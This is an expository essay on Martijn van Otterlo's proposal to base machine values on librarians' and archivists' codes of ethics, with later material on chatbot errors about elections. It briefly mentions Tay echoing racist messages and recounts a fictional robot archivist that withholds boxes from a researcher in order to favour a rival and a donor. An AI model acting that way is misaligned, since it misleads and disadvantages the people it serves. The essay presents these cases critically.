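# Martijn van Otterlo on building explicit ethics into autonomous systems

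## Van Otterlo's position and the ideas it rests on

Martijn van Otterlo is a Dutch researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data how to behave. In a handful of papers from 2017 and 2018, he proposed a way to give such programs ethical values. People first write the values down in a form that people can read and machines can execute, and the program then learns from data whatever the written values leave open. He looked to existing professional codes of ethics as a starting point for the written values. His main case was software that decides who gets to see which information, as librarians and archivists once did.

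*From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes* (Van Otterlo, 2018) proposed that systems start from "human-agreed ethical values" and learn only the further knowledge that a particular field requires. A popular idea at the time was to have machines learn human values by watching people. Van Otterlo, who had spent his career on learning systems, did not object to that in principle, but he thought that starting from nothing in fields with published norms made poor use of what people already knew. *On Requirements and Design Criteria for Explainability in Legal AI* (Van Otterlo and Atzmueller, 2018) extended the approach from libraries to AI in general, and to law especially.

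### His work before and after the ethics papers

Van Otterlo came to ethics from two technical fields: reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and logic-based learning, in which it learns rules about objects and their relations. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *The Logic of Adaptive Behavior*, combined the two. In 2010 he and three co-authors introduced DTProbLog, a programming language for decisions under uncertainty, which he later used to write his ethical examples. In 2012 he and Marco Wiering edited the handbook *Reinforcement Learning: State-of-the-Art*.

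From 2013 he also wrote about what such systems do to people. A chapter that year dealt with profiling, the statistical prediction of traits that a person may never have disclosed. A 2014 article on automated experiments borrowed from *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community run on behavioural conditioning, to describe where platforms that experiment on their users could lead. *The Libraryness of Calculative Devices* (2015), a chapter that his own reference lists date to 2016, discussed algorithms as librarians. He developed the theme further in a contribution to *Archives in Liquid Times*, a 2017 collection edited by Smit, Glaudemans and Jonker.

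Van Otterlo makes most of his argument in two papers, both of which list his affiliation as the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. One is the conference paper on black and white boxes. The other is a much longer survey, *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (van Otterlo, 2018), which sets out a research strategy called IntERMeDIUM for building machine librarians on codes of ethics. Later in 2018 he was at Tilburg University, where he wrote the paper with Atzmueller and an introduction for a Dutch mathematics journal. While there, he also contributed to a workshop paper, *From Context Mediation to Declarative Values and Explainability* (Nalepa, van Otterlo and colleagues, 2018), which linked value alignment to people's trust in AI systems and to readable representations.

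The last entries on the bibliographic page *Martijn van Otterlo* are a 2019 paper on personalised digital health, a 2020 paper on explainable AI for legal settings and a 2021 volume of proceedings. No later statement by him on codes of ethics for machines has been found, nor any on whether large language models changed his mind. His argument dates from 2017 and 2018, when he had in mind search engines, recommenders, game-playing programs and robots.

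### Rewards, values and codes

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly chooses an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its choices to increase its total reward. In one of van Otterlo's examples, a program tries different online advertisements on visitors and uses their clicks to decide what to show next.

The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers. Since outcomes are uncertain, the program compares actions by their expected utility, which for an action *a* is

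EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

the utility U of each possible outcome *o*, multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action, and summed over all outcomes. Suppose that 5 in 100 visitors click on advertisement A and 1 in 1,000 buys something, while for advertisement B the figures are 2 in 100 and 4 in 1,000. If a click earns a reward of 1 and nothing else counts, A scores 0.05 and B 0.02, so the program shows A. If only a sale earns the reward, A scores 0.001 and B 0.004, and the program shows B. The visitors and the learning method are the same in both cases. Only the definition of a good outcome has changed, which is why van Otterlo remarks that whoever chooses the reward function has great power.

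Van Otterlo's (2018) article in the mathematics journal, *Ethics and the value(s) of Artificial Intelligence*, called reinforcement learning "an ideal model for computational ethics". This depends on an assumption he makes almost in passing, that moral values can "assumably" be equated with reward values. Anyone who thinks that a promise or a right is not a quantity will reject the model. The support he cites is a 2017 experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues, who put people in a virtual-reality driving simulator and had them choose what to hit. A single "value-of-life" scale described the choices well, though people became less consistent under time pressure. Because the experiment tested split-second choices between victims, it provides little evidence about whether an archivist's duties to donors, researchers and the people named in the files fit on one scale. Van Otterlo himself counts the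 difficulty of putting values on one scale among the obstacles to learning them.

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the procedure by inferring, from observed behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. Suppose a librarian repeatedly leaves the desk to walk visitors to the right shelf, although pointing would be quicker. A program that records this could infer a reward function in which a visitor's finding the book counts for more than a minute of staff time. Unlike plain imitation, such a function can also be applied to situations the librarian never met. But the same walks fit a librarian who simply dislikes sitting down, and more observations of the same kind won't settle which explanation is right.

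Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Van Otterlo gives the example of a police AI tasked with reducing crime, which could do so by making all citizens stay at home forever. His papers are not quite consistent about whose values matter. The mathematics article refers to human values, while the conference paper quotes a definition from Taylor and colleagues (2017) on which behaviour should align with the interest of the system's *operators*. The difference may be small for a household robot, but the operator of a search engine funded by advertising can have interests that conflict with the reader's. Van Otterlo's proposal makes most sense if alignment means agreement with human values more broadly.

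A code of ethics is a public document in which a profession states its values and the conduct it expects of members. In its 1955 code, the Society of American Archivists asked archivists to promote access to records as far as the public interest allows, while carefully observing any proper restrictions on their use. Van Otterlo uses this sentence as an example of what a machine might start from. It gives a general direction but doesn't specify which restrictions are proper or how to weigh the public interest against a family's wish for silence. He wants the machine to fill these gaps through learning.

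### Explicit and implicit ethics

Van Otterlo's programme builds on a distinction the philosopher James Moor drew in 2006 between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A machine is an implicit ethical agent if its designers built it to behave acceptably without putting any ethical principles inside it. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum and debits the right account, but nothing in it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons from them to an action.

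The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson took up the distinction in their 2007 article *Machine Ethics*. They argued that explicitness determines whether the machine or its programmer makes the ethical judgment, and that only an explicit representation of principles gives a machine "the ability to justify ethical judgments". Van Otterlo adopts this last point, quoting the passage in his long survey and again with Atzmueller.

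Library lending systems show the difference. One system never reveals what a patron has read because its designers gave it no screen for doing so. A second contains the rule that reading records are confidential, applies it to each request, and prints it with any refusal. Both protect patrons equally well in ordinary cases. But suppose a professor asks for the records of a student suspected of plagiarism, a dilemma from the library literature that van Otterlo cites. The second system can show which principle forbids disclosure, and the library can debate whether that principle should hold in this case. A third system, a neural network trained on thousands of librarians' decisions, might also refuse, but an inspector would find numerical weights inside it, and any reason given for the refusal would be reconstructed afterward.

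Van Otterlo proposes principles that are both explicit and written in advance, but a principle can be explicit without being written in advance. A program can learn a readable principle from examples, and van Otterlo mentions the Andersons' work among cases where researchers used readable, or "declarative", learning methods for ethics. The argument from justification therefore supports explicit principles wherever they come from. To show that they should come from a professional code, he needs further reasons, based on the experience and agreement that such codes contain.

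He also found the existing explicit systems too rigid, because many of them handled symbols well but could not compute with uncertainty and utility. He proposed adding probabilities and utilities to the logic. This can make decisions harder to justify, a problem he does not dwell on. If a program refuses a request because privacy has a weight of 30 and access a weight of 10, an inspector can read both numbers, but if the weights came from a data set, the inspector gets no further explanation of why privacy outweighs access.

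### Stating a value, weighing it and ruling something out

Writing a value down does not settle what happens when it conflicts with another. Van Otterlo writes that a machine would use the code of ethics "as a guide or constraint", but these are very different roles.

An archive program that must decide whether to release a file might have code *stating* that access is good and that exposing a living person's secrets is bad. Suppose it *weighs* these values with invented numbers, where release is worth 10, exposure is worth −30, and *p* is the probability that release exposes someone. The expected utility of release is 10 − 30*p*, against 0 for a refusal, so the program releases the file whenever *p* is below one third. If the applicant is a famous historian and release is worth 60, the expected utility is 60 − 30*p*, which is positive even when exposure is certain. The program then always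 releases the file to the historian, although its code still states that exposing secrets is bad.

A hard *constraint*, by contrast, rules out an option before the program weighs benefits and penalties. Under the rule "never release a file that would expose a living person", the program cannot release such a file, however large the benefit. A very high penalty only approximates this, because a large enough benefit will outweigh any finite penalty.

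Some passages suggest that van Otterlo wanted constraints. He says that learning should fine-tune behaviour within the boundaries of the code, and he suggests that the part of a code that lists values should shape the machine's rewards, while the part that prescribes conduct should act directly on its choice of actions. But he also describes his machines as utilitarian, meaning that they choose whatever is best on balance for everyone affected, and says that individual rights are safe because all values and decision procedures are open to inspection. Inspection is a weaker safeguard than a constraint, which would have kept a person's file closed. It only lets somebody discover that the program has traded that person's privacy away, and perhaps get the weights changed for the next case. His archive example does contain hard constraints, but they only ensure that each document goes to one researcher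 and that no researcher gets more than one.

### Bias as something to declare

Van Otterlo uses "bias" to mean any prior knowledge or preference that steers what a system learns and does, which is broader than the everyday sense of unfairness. His usage is close to the technical one in machine learning, where a program without prior assumptions has no grounds for generalising from the examples it has seen to those it hasn't. He gives the example of a robot that learns to rearrange objects on a shelf. Its makers can tell it beforehand that green objects are usually heavy, or that nothing will rest on top of a ball. Both statements are biases, and each makes the task easier if it is true.

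Bias in this sense can be good or bad, and open or hidden. Van Otterlo illustrates open and hidden bias with two rules for a bank. One refuses life insurance to every woman over 60, in a line of code that anyone can read. The other multiplies some function of sex by some function of age and refuses the policy when the result exceeds 3.78. If both rules make exactly the same decisions, they discriminate equally, but a critic can detect the discrimination just by reading the rule only in the first case. To find it in the second, the critic would need the two functions, the reason for the threshold, and probably the data they came from.

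A code of ethics is a bias of the open kind. Van Otterlo calls it "a fully transparent bias on the behavior of professionals". Archivists are supposed to lean towards access, and the profession publishes this so that outsiders can hold its members to it. He wants the same for machines. The bank's first rule shows the limits of this approach, because it is perfectly transparent and still unjust. Declaring a bias gives people something definite to object to, but it relies on them to object.

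## Why algorithms that control information need stated values

Of all hidden biases, van Otterlo worried most about those in software that people use to find information. He called such software a gatekeeper, a word he used for any person, institution or algorithm that decides who gets access to which information. Archivists are almost literally gatekeepers. Visitors to most archives cannot browse the shelves, and the catalogue may describe a whole box only as tax records from 2016, so researchers depend on the archivist to learn what is there.

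Van Otterlo sorts an archivist's work into selecting what to keep, arranging it, and describing it so that others can find it. Search engines do much the same. Their crawlers collect some web pages and miss others, which searchers then can't find, and their ranking puts most results below the first screen, where hardly anyone looks. Social media companies also remove material. Facebook took down the "napalm girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack, because its rules forbade nudity, and later put it back. An archivist might hesitate over the same picture, but archivists and librarians have published what they think they owe to readers and to the people in their records. Van Otterlo found it unclear who at Facebook decided such matters.

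Even a simple ranking contains a judgment about what matters. Van Otterlo illustrates this with an experiment by Birkbak and Carlsen, who turned the mottos of Google, Facebook and Twitter into three rules for ranking the same small set of scientific papers. The Google rule counted all citations, the Facebook rule favoured citations from an author's own co-authors, and the Twitter rule favoured citations from everyone else. If one paper has 100 citations, 5 of them from co-authors, and another has 30, 20 of them from co-authors, the first ranks higher under the Google and Twitter rules and the second ranks higher under the Facebook rule. There is no mathematical reason to call either order neutral.

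Researchers disagree about how much power this gives the companies. Van Otterlo thought search engines could sway elections, and he worried about filter bubbles, in which software keeps showing people what they already believe. In *Algorithmic Gatekeeping for Professional Communicators*, a 2023 book with case studies from YouTube and Instagram, Van Dalen agrees that algorithms affect what people see but denies that they alone determine it, since audiences and professional communicators also shape the outcome. The case for stated values depends only on the weaker claim that algorithms have some influence. Librarians publish their profession's norms even though they don't control what a town believes.

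### Librarians, Facebook and suicide

Van Otterlo's main contrast between old and new gatekeepers of information concerns suicide. In *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?*, Južnič, Urbanija and colleagues (2001) tested whether librarians in Slovenian public libraries would be reluctant to help with ethically disputed topics. "Mystery shoppers" posing as ordinary patrons asked about suicide, necrophilia and pictures of corpses. Most librarians were not shocked and handled the questions like any others. They helped "as much as they felt inclined to do so", the researchers wrote, and moral judgments about the topic made no difference.

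In 2017 Facebook was working on software to predict which of its users might attempt suicide. Van Otterlo imagines a message telling a user's friend that the algorithm has analysed several weeks of the user's posts and estimates the probability of suicide at 0.63, with medium confidence, and asking the friend to keep an eye on him. The librarians treated a question about suicide as a request for information, whereas Facebook treated ordinary posts as evidence about the person and planned to act on it. Van Otterlo adds that the librarians had simple, open guidelines, while Facebook set its policy alone, disclosed only part of its intentions and had commercial interests.

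Prediction also introduces errors that the librarians could not make. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 out of 100,000 users are in danger, and that the software catches 90 of them but also flags 1 in 100 of the users who are not in danger. That adds 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of the messages of concern are about someone who is at no risk. But some of the 90 would never have asked anyone for help, which is the best argument for what Facebook was doing.

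The librarians' side of the contrast is weaker than van Otterlo suggests. Južnič and colleagues concluded that the issue was the quality of reference services, not ethics, and librarians who help as much as they feel inclined to are not obviously following a guideline. The experiment shows that the librarians did not judge the requests, but not that a published code was the reason.

Neutrality can also do harm. A person who asks how to commit suicide may be a novelist or may intend to do it that night, and a librarian who is strictly neutral would give the same book in either case. Van Otterlo concedes in a parenthesis that the librarians' guidelines may cause ethical problems because some librarians follow them so strictly.

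Matthew Boylan, a reference librarian at the New York Public Library, faced the problem around 2010. As he recounted in American Libraries, the police called because a 16-year-old girl was threatening to jump from a bridge and her only identification was a library card. Boylan confirmed that the caller was a policeman, then used the card's barcode to identify her. She survived. The library asked him to write a policy for its roughly 2,500 employees. He contacted the 12 largest public libraries in the United States and found that almost none had a specific policy. His policy tells staff to call the emergency services even if the threat is not imminent, and to suggest a hotline. He also writes that staff should report any mention of suicide, which is hard to reconcile with treating a request for a book on suicide like any other request.

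So librarians intervene too, and most of the large American libraries had no open guideline for the case where it mattered most. They still differ from algorithms in how they intervene. New York's policy fits on one side of an index card, and anyone can read its main points in a magazine. Staff apply it when somebody threatens suicide, without a program searching weeks of posts for warning signs.

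Outsiders can also dispute a rule if it is public. TH Köln's *Edili*, a German collection of case studies in library ethics, includes one by Hermann Rösch about a clinic director who asks a nearby library to remove its books on suicide because patients might be tempted. The library can refuse, comply, or move the books off the open shelves. Rösch checks each option against the professional codes, which reject censorship and so favour refusal, and notes that refusing would leave the vulnerable patients with access to the books. The director can read the same codes and reply that they give the patients too little weight. Facebook's partial disclosures gave its users much less basis for an objection.

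### Five classes of algorithm

Software can do more with information than predict suicide. For a course on the ethics of algorithms, van Otterlo sorted algorithms into five classes by how much they can do on their own, and considered which ethical problems come with each.

Algorithms in the first class infer, either by reasoning over data as it is or by searching through it, as a library catalogue or a translation program does. The problem they add is mainly privacy, because facts that were harmless in separate files can become revealing once a program links them. Van Otterlo quotes Warner and Stone, who wrote in 1970 that people still had some privacy because "Big Brother has trouble scanning all his files at once".

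Algorithms that learn go further by inferring things that the data don't record. Researchers have used people's Facebook likes to predict whether they were gay or Muslim, and a program might classify someone as depressed before that person knows it. Such predictions can be accurate for a group but wrong about a particular person in it. They also change with the data, which makes mistakes harder to trace.

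Programs in the third class optimise by looking for the actions that earn the highest reward. The fourth class consists of robots, which can injure people, and networked sensors, which can record people without their noticing. Van Otterlo's own BLIIPS project used visitors' smartphones to guide them through a public library to the right shelf, and he admitted that such projects easily raise questions of surveillance. The fifth class is superintelligence, software that surpasses human intelligence, which adds the question of whether a machine can bear moral responsibility. He leaves most of that discussion aside.

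The classes rank algorithms by capability, which is a poor guide to the harm they do. Van Otterlo's own opening example is Pokémon Go, a fairly simple phone game that annoyed locals in 2016 when it drew crowds of players to a Dutch beach to hunt virtual creatures. Today's systems also don't stay within one class. A chatbot can search, it has learned from text, and its developers have usually tuned it to score well on a reward, so it combines the problems of the first three classes.

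### Who defines a good result

Optimising programs often experiment on people. To find out whether a different order of news stories would keep readers longer, a program has to show that order to some of them. Netflix, in van Otterlo's account, mixed personalised suggestions with fairly random ones to see what happened. In the best-known case, researchers reduced the number of cheerful or gloomy posts in the feeds of nearly 700,000 Facebook users for a week in 2012, and the users' own posts shifted very slightly in the same direction. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, examined the controversy that followed and found that advocates and critics of data science drew on different analogies. Comparing the experiment to a medical trial implies that every user had to consent, whereas comparing it to a shop rearranging its shelves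 implies that consent was unnecessary.

Van Otterlo asks whether such experiments require new forms of informed consent. He also asks who defines the reward function and so decides what is good, a question that consent would not settle. He points out that there are often two sets of rewards. In Pokémon Go, the program gives players creatures in order to increase the attention and money the company receives.

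Programs that optimise over many users also tend to do well only on average. Suppose 100 readers all rate their present feed 5 out of 10, while a new feed would get a 6 from 90 of them and a 0 from the other 10. The new feed raises the average from 5 to 5.4, so a program rewarded for the average would switch to it, leaving ten people with a feed that is useless to them. Van Otterlo objects to this in commercial systems, but the utilitarian ethics he wants to program also maximises average good, and he grants in a footnote that this could be bad for specific individuals. The ten readers could see why they lost out if the reward function were published, but they would still have the worse feed.

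His essay in *Archives in Liquid Times* illustrates the problem with a story about a robot archivist called Paul, who guides a researcher to 16 boxes and withholds five more. A rival with better citation figures and more social media coverage is working on a similar question, and Paul estimates that the papers will have more impact if the rival publishes alone. Paul must also protect the company that donated the papers, and the company decides which publicity is the right kind. The researcher learns the reason and finds it unfair, but can only accept it.

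### Promises, disclosure and law

Van Otterlo did not expect companies to solve this themselves. He lists three promises by Google: never to show advertisements with search results, never to combine data from services such as Gmail and YouTube, and not to merge data from its advertising firm DoubleClick with other data unless users agreed. By his account, Google broke them in 2002, 2014 and 2016. The first two dates are unreliable, since Google was already selling search advertisements in 2000 and pooled data across its services under a new privacy policy in 2012. But his point that a company can withdraw a promise it made alone doesn't depend on the dates. Professional codes are also a form of self-regulation, but no single library can rewrite one. That protection would disappear if a company adopted a code and kept sole control of the program containing it.

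He also expected less from disclosure than many others did. Facebook and Google keep their exact ranking methods secret, but few users could understand such large models even if they were published. The most effective measure he found, in work by Diakopoulos, was to always tell people when an algorithm is involved. He cites a review by Acquisti and colleagues, who concluded that policies relying only on informing people are unlikely to protect their privacy, a doubt that also applies to his own proposal.

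Van Otterlo thought the law moved too slowly. The app Girls Around Me, for example, used check-ins on the social network Foursquare to show which women were nearby, without breaking any law. European rules at the time covered the collection and use of personal data, but he considered algorithms themselves largely unregulated.

The European Union has since changed this with its Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what users see. Online platforms must state in plain language the main parameters of these systems and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling. They must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose, including those to fundamental rights and elections.

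Enforcement of the act began slowly. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to stop switching Dutch users back to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. That December the European Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million on X, for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, rather than for its feed. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its personalised recommender. The act requires companies to disclose much of the information that van Otterlo complained they withheld, but it has far fewer provisions on what a feed should value. A platform whose feed favours whatever keeps people watching could meet the disclosure duty by stating this, and only the vaguer duty to reduce risks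 would restrict it.

### From a list of links to a single answer

In his 2018 survey, van Otterlo thought that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa threatened users' autonomy, their ability to make their own choices, more than search engines did. A search engine can return a list from which the user chooses, but an assistant cannot sensibly read out a list of links, so it gives one answer. He was happy for a machine to answer directly how high the Eiffel Tower is, but not whether there is a God.

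Chatbots now give a single answer on a screen that could show a list. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR reporter McQue (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

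McQue's report, published the day before the US midterm elections, drew on the Dewey Square Group's test of seven chatbots with real voters' questions, run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the report, 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained mistakes serious enough that a voter relying on them might miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The seven also included AI Mode and AI Overviews, which are part of Google's search engine, so van Otterlo's distinction between search and assistants has become less clear.

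Error rates vary with what testers ask and what they count as an error. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found problems in 29% of answers to general voting questions in English. More than half of those answers were only incomplete or unclear, but the rest, 12% of all answers, were outdated or inaccurate and could have misled someone. A Forum AI study, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

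None of these figures shows that voters would do better with search results. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate. In the test reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time, and the researcher Morgan Wack pointed out that search tools had never been neutral either.

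Most of the voting errors are also failures of knowledge. A code of ethics would not have given Claude the Michigan registration deadline, which it got wrong. Stated values matter more when a voter asks whom to vote for. Bot Mutiny reports that when NPR pressed five chatbots on this question, four produced lists of candidates. A librarian asked the same question could explain a refusal by citing the profession's norm of neutrality.

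A chatbot's answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reported on researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who are studying how chatbots answer election questions, and who thought it too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias. If answers do vary by user, a single user would have difficulty detecting a chatbot's leanings. A library's display table, by contrast, holds the same books for every visitor, so anyone can see what the librarian has chosen to promote.

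## Professional codes as the starting point for machine values

Van Otterlo proposed basing machine values on the codes of ethics that archivists and librarians had been publishing for decades. He argues that machines cannot easily learn values from behaviour alone, that professions have already agreed on their values, that their codes are public, and that a machine can execute a code. He needs all four claims, because even an agreed and public code is useless to a machine that cannot follow it, and the code would be unnecessary if machines could learn values just by watching people.

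### Learning values by watching people

Van Otterlo had worked on machines that learn from people, including a robot that rearranged objects on a shelf. It pushed the objects around to find out how they behave, watched a person rearrange some of them, then worked out its own way to reach a similar result. Someone has to decide whether such a robot should copy the exact movements, reproduce the final arrangement, or learn what good arrangements have in common. The same question arises for a machine that watches an archivist. In his essay for *Archives in Liquid Times*, van Otterlo wanted the machine to learn how to appraise documents and to ignore irrelevant behavior, such as the archivist scratching their nose.

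An archivist's reasons are harder to observe than the objects a robot handles. Van Otterlo notes that human values can mix intuition with reasoning and work on several timescales. An archivist who closes a file for 50 years is preventing a harm that nobody watching the reading room will see. The machine also needs to share the archivist's concepts, since it can't learn to respect donors without some concept of a donor.

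He granted that learning might work for car accidents, where the choices are simpler. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) randomly paired objects, animals and people as obstacles in a driving simulator, and fitted several statistical models to the drivers' pooled choices. One model had a separate number for every pair of obstacles. A simpler one gave each obstacle a single number, its value of life, so ten kinds of obstacle would need 10 numbers instead of 45. With made-up values of 3 for a child and 1 for a dog, this model would predict that drivers spare the child with probability 1/(1 + e^−(3 − 1)), or about 88%. The simpler model fitted well, and the virtual reality was probably not the reason, since text surveys lead to largely the same choices, according to *How does the method change what we measure?*.

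How carmakers should use such data is a separate question. Keeling (2017), in a commentary under the same title, objected to the researchers' approach, summarising it as moving from the claim that moral judgments depend on context to the claim that cars should follow people's judgments in that context. Sütfeld and colleagues expected simple models to work only for a small and specific set of situations, so by their own standard a machine archivist would need data from archives.

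Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object more generally to learned values because facts about what people do cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users, and when some of them sent it racist messages, it replied with racist messages of its own. Kim and colleagues therefore want machines to start from explicit principles, as van Otterlo does. They also discuss designs in which written rules limit what a machine may learn from observation, but they argue that the same objection applies if the machine still picks up norms within those limits. Van Otterlo's machine would do so, because it learns from people how much weight to give each value in the code.

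A code does make the learning easier. Suppose it specifies that access is good, that exposing someone's secrets is bad, and that nothing else counts. An archivist releases a file with a 20% risk of exposure and refuses to release one with a 50% risk. If release has a value of 1 and exposure a value of −*c*, the first decision makes sense only if 1 − 0.2*c* is positive, and the second only if 1 − 0.5*c* is negative, so *c* must lie between 2 and 5. Without the code, the machine would also have to consider that the archivist disliked the second applicant. If that was the real reason for the refusal, the code has led the machine to mistake a prejudice for a concern about privacy.

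### Values a profession has already agreed on

Professional codes change over time. According to van Otterlo, the Society of American Archivists wrote its first code in 1955, added commentaries in 1992, removed them in 2005, and published a statement of core values alongside the code in 2012. It revised both in 2020.

It would matter a great deal which version of the code a machine was built on. The 1992 commentary told archivists to consult the code and "the judgment of experienced archivists" when the code's goals appeared to conflict with an institution's policies. For a machine, that is an instruction to ask a human. A machine built on the 2005 text would lack that instruction because the society had dropped the commentary, apparently in part for fear of legal liability.

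The 1992 code also asked archivists to tell researchers about others working on the same materials and, if both agreed, to exchange their names. Paul, the fictional robot archivist who withheld five boxes because a rival had better citation figures, could have introduced the two researchers instead. In his conference paper, van Otterlo attributes this rule to the 2012 code, although his long survey quotes it from the 1992 version. He also attributes to the 2012 code a sentence on making archives accessible to everyone, which comes from the Universal Declaration on Archives. Such errors are minor in a paper but could give a machine the wrong duties if they were programmed into it.

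Van Otterlo asked whether archivists, committees of experts, programmers, or the public by some democratic method should pick the code, but left the question open. In his favour, the codes he compares have much in common. The Dutch archivists' code of 1997 is organised differently from the American one but contains similar values, and library codes share its commitment to access. Each revision of a code is also dated and written down, so people can argue about it. Values that a machine keeps adjusting from experience can drift without anyone noticing, and he warns that any adaptive ethical program may eventually do this.

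The agreement is also among professionals, and readers and the people named in the files may not have had a say in it. Employers can write codes too. Ferguson, Thornley and Gibb, in *Beyond codes of ethics*, mention a code of conduct at Library and Archives Canada that promoted a "duty of loyalty" to the government, which could conflict with the international librarians' code. A machine that started from the Canadian code might favour the government where one that started from the international code would favour the reader. Kim and colleagues would add that even unanimous agreement shows only what archivists believe. They want principles that ethical theory can justify independently of those beliefs, although philosophers have not agreed on a theory either.

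Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 article *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* supports van Otterlo in one respect. It compares AI development with medicine and finds that AI development lacks common aims, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong accountability. The article is about principles for AI developers, such as the 23 Asilomar principles of 2017, which van Otterlo cites as a code of ethics for the field. Archivists do at least have a long professional history, but their code works alongside training, colleagues and employers, and a machine would take over only the text of the code.

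### What a public code leaves open

Van Otterlo lists five purposes of a code of ethics: to discipline, advise, educate, and inspire members, and to show outsiders what to expect. He most wants codes for machines to serve the last purpose. He concedes that codes can be "non-committal" and that the real dilemmas come when their values conflict.

Ferguson and colleagues show how common such conflicts are. They interviewed 77 people in Britain, Ireland and Australia, most of them librarians, archivists or academics, and collected 86 cases, of which 11 were already public. They judged 59 of the other 75 to be real dilemmas of information ethics. Professional ethics clashed with the employer's demands in 15 cases, with social obligations in 14 and with potential harm in 11. Access to information clashed with privacy in 10 cases and with censorship in another 10, and ethics clashed with the law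 in six. Some cases fall into more than one category.

They also cite an example from the literature in which a university president ordered the library to reclassify all its material on creationism as science. A code under which librarians should serve both their readers and their institution would cover both sides of this dispute without settling it.

The people Ferguson and colleagues interviewed, apart from representatives of professional associations, rarely mentioned codes when they explained where they looked for guidance. One association received about one ethical enquiry a year. In a survey of reference librarians that the researchers cite, 58% consulted colleagues about dilemmas and only 26% consulted the American Library Association's code. The researchers found the codes satisfactory on access and confidentiality, but thought the codes failed to address the problems of digital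 work, where van Otterlo's machines would operate. New technology made an appreciable difference in 22 of the 59 cases (37%, although the paper gives just over 27%).

Writers on library ethics have said for years that codes are not enough. In *Information ethics for twenty-first century library professionals*, Fallis (2007) argued that librarians also need courses in ethics. *Information ethics* (2019), a text on the website of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), acknowledges that a professional's final decision "may, or may not derive directly" from a code's principles.

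A code of ethics may not influence software developers at all. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and the instruction had no observable effect on their decisions. The experiment was not about van Otterlo's proposal, and he could even argue from it that if people ignore codes, a machine that cannot ignore one would be an improvement.

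He could also reply that librarians who never open the code may have learned its principles in training, and Ferguson and colleagues did find a strong awareness of those principles. Van Otterlo did not think that codes were complete, and he wanted learning to fill the gaps. But the gaps are largest where values conflict, so the machine would have to learn the hardest part of ethics from people's behaviour, which he considered a poor source. The code makes a more modest contribution, in that a machine built on a code that lists both access and privacy should not overlook either.

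### From enforcing a code to executing it

Van Otterlo's strategy for putting codes into machines, IntERMeDIUM, takes its name from the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider's term for a link between people and the world's knowledge. The capital letters stand for eight features of the machine librarian or archivist, which he calls a codementalist:

- Intentional: people can describe the machine as having beliefs, desires and goals, much as they describe one another.
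- Executable: the code of ethics becomes part of a program that runs.
- Reward-based: the code's core values shape the machine's rewards, and experience adjusts their relative weights.
- Moral: the research concentrates on ethics and leaves skills such as perception and language to the rest of AI.
- Declarative: people can inspect the machine's values at any time, and it can explain its decisions in terms of them.
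- Inductive: the machine keeps learning what the code leaves open, partly by asking human professionals for advice.
- Utilitarian: it chooses what is best on balance for everyone affected.
- Machine: the main work gradually passes from people to machines, and people become trainers.

Van Otterlo calls the code in such a system a "moral contract between human and machine". His conference paper relates the phrase to machine learning with contracts, in which engineers specify what a learning component must do so that other parts of a system can rely on it. This technical sense describes his proposal better than the ordinary sense of a contract, because the machine does not agree to anything and its makers are the ones making a promise to its users.

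Van Otterlo called for "executable" codes in answer to a proposal to make archivists' codes enforceable, as in law and medicine, where people who break the rules can lose their licence. Punishment comes after the harm, and he wanted the program to behave correctly in the first place. For example, American archivists had an old rule against profiting from the commercial exploitation of records in their custody. An archivist who sold letters might face a hearing under an enforceable code, while an executable code should prevent the sale. But a hearing might reveal that the archivist had sold duplicates to repair a leaking roof, whereas a programmer has to decide beforehand whether that counts as profit.

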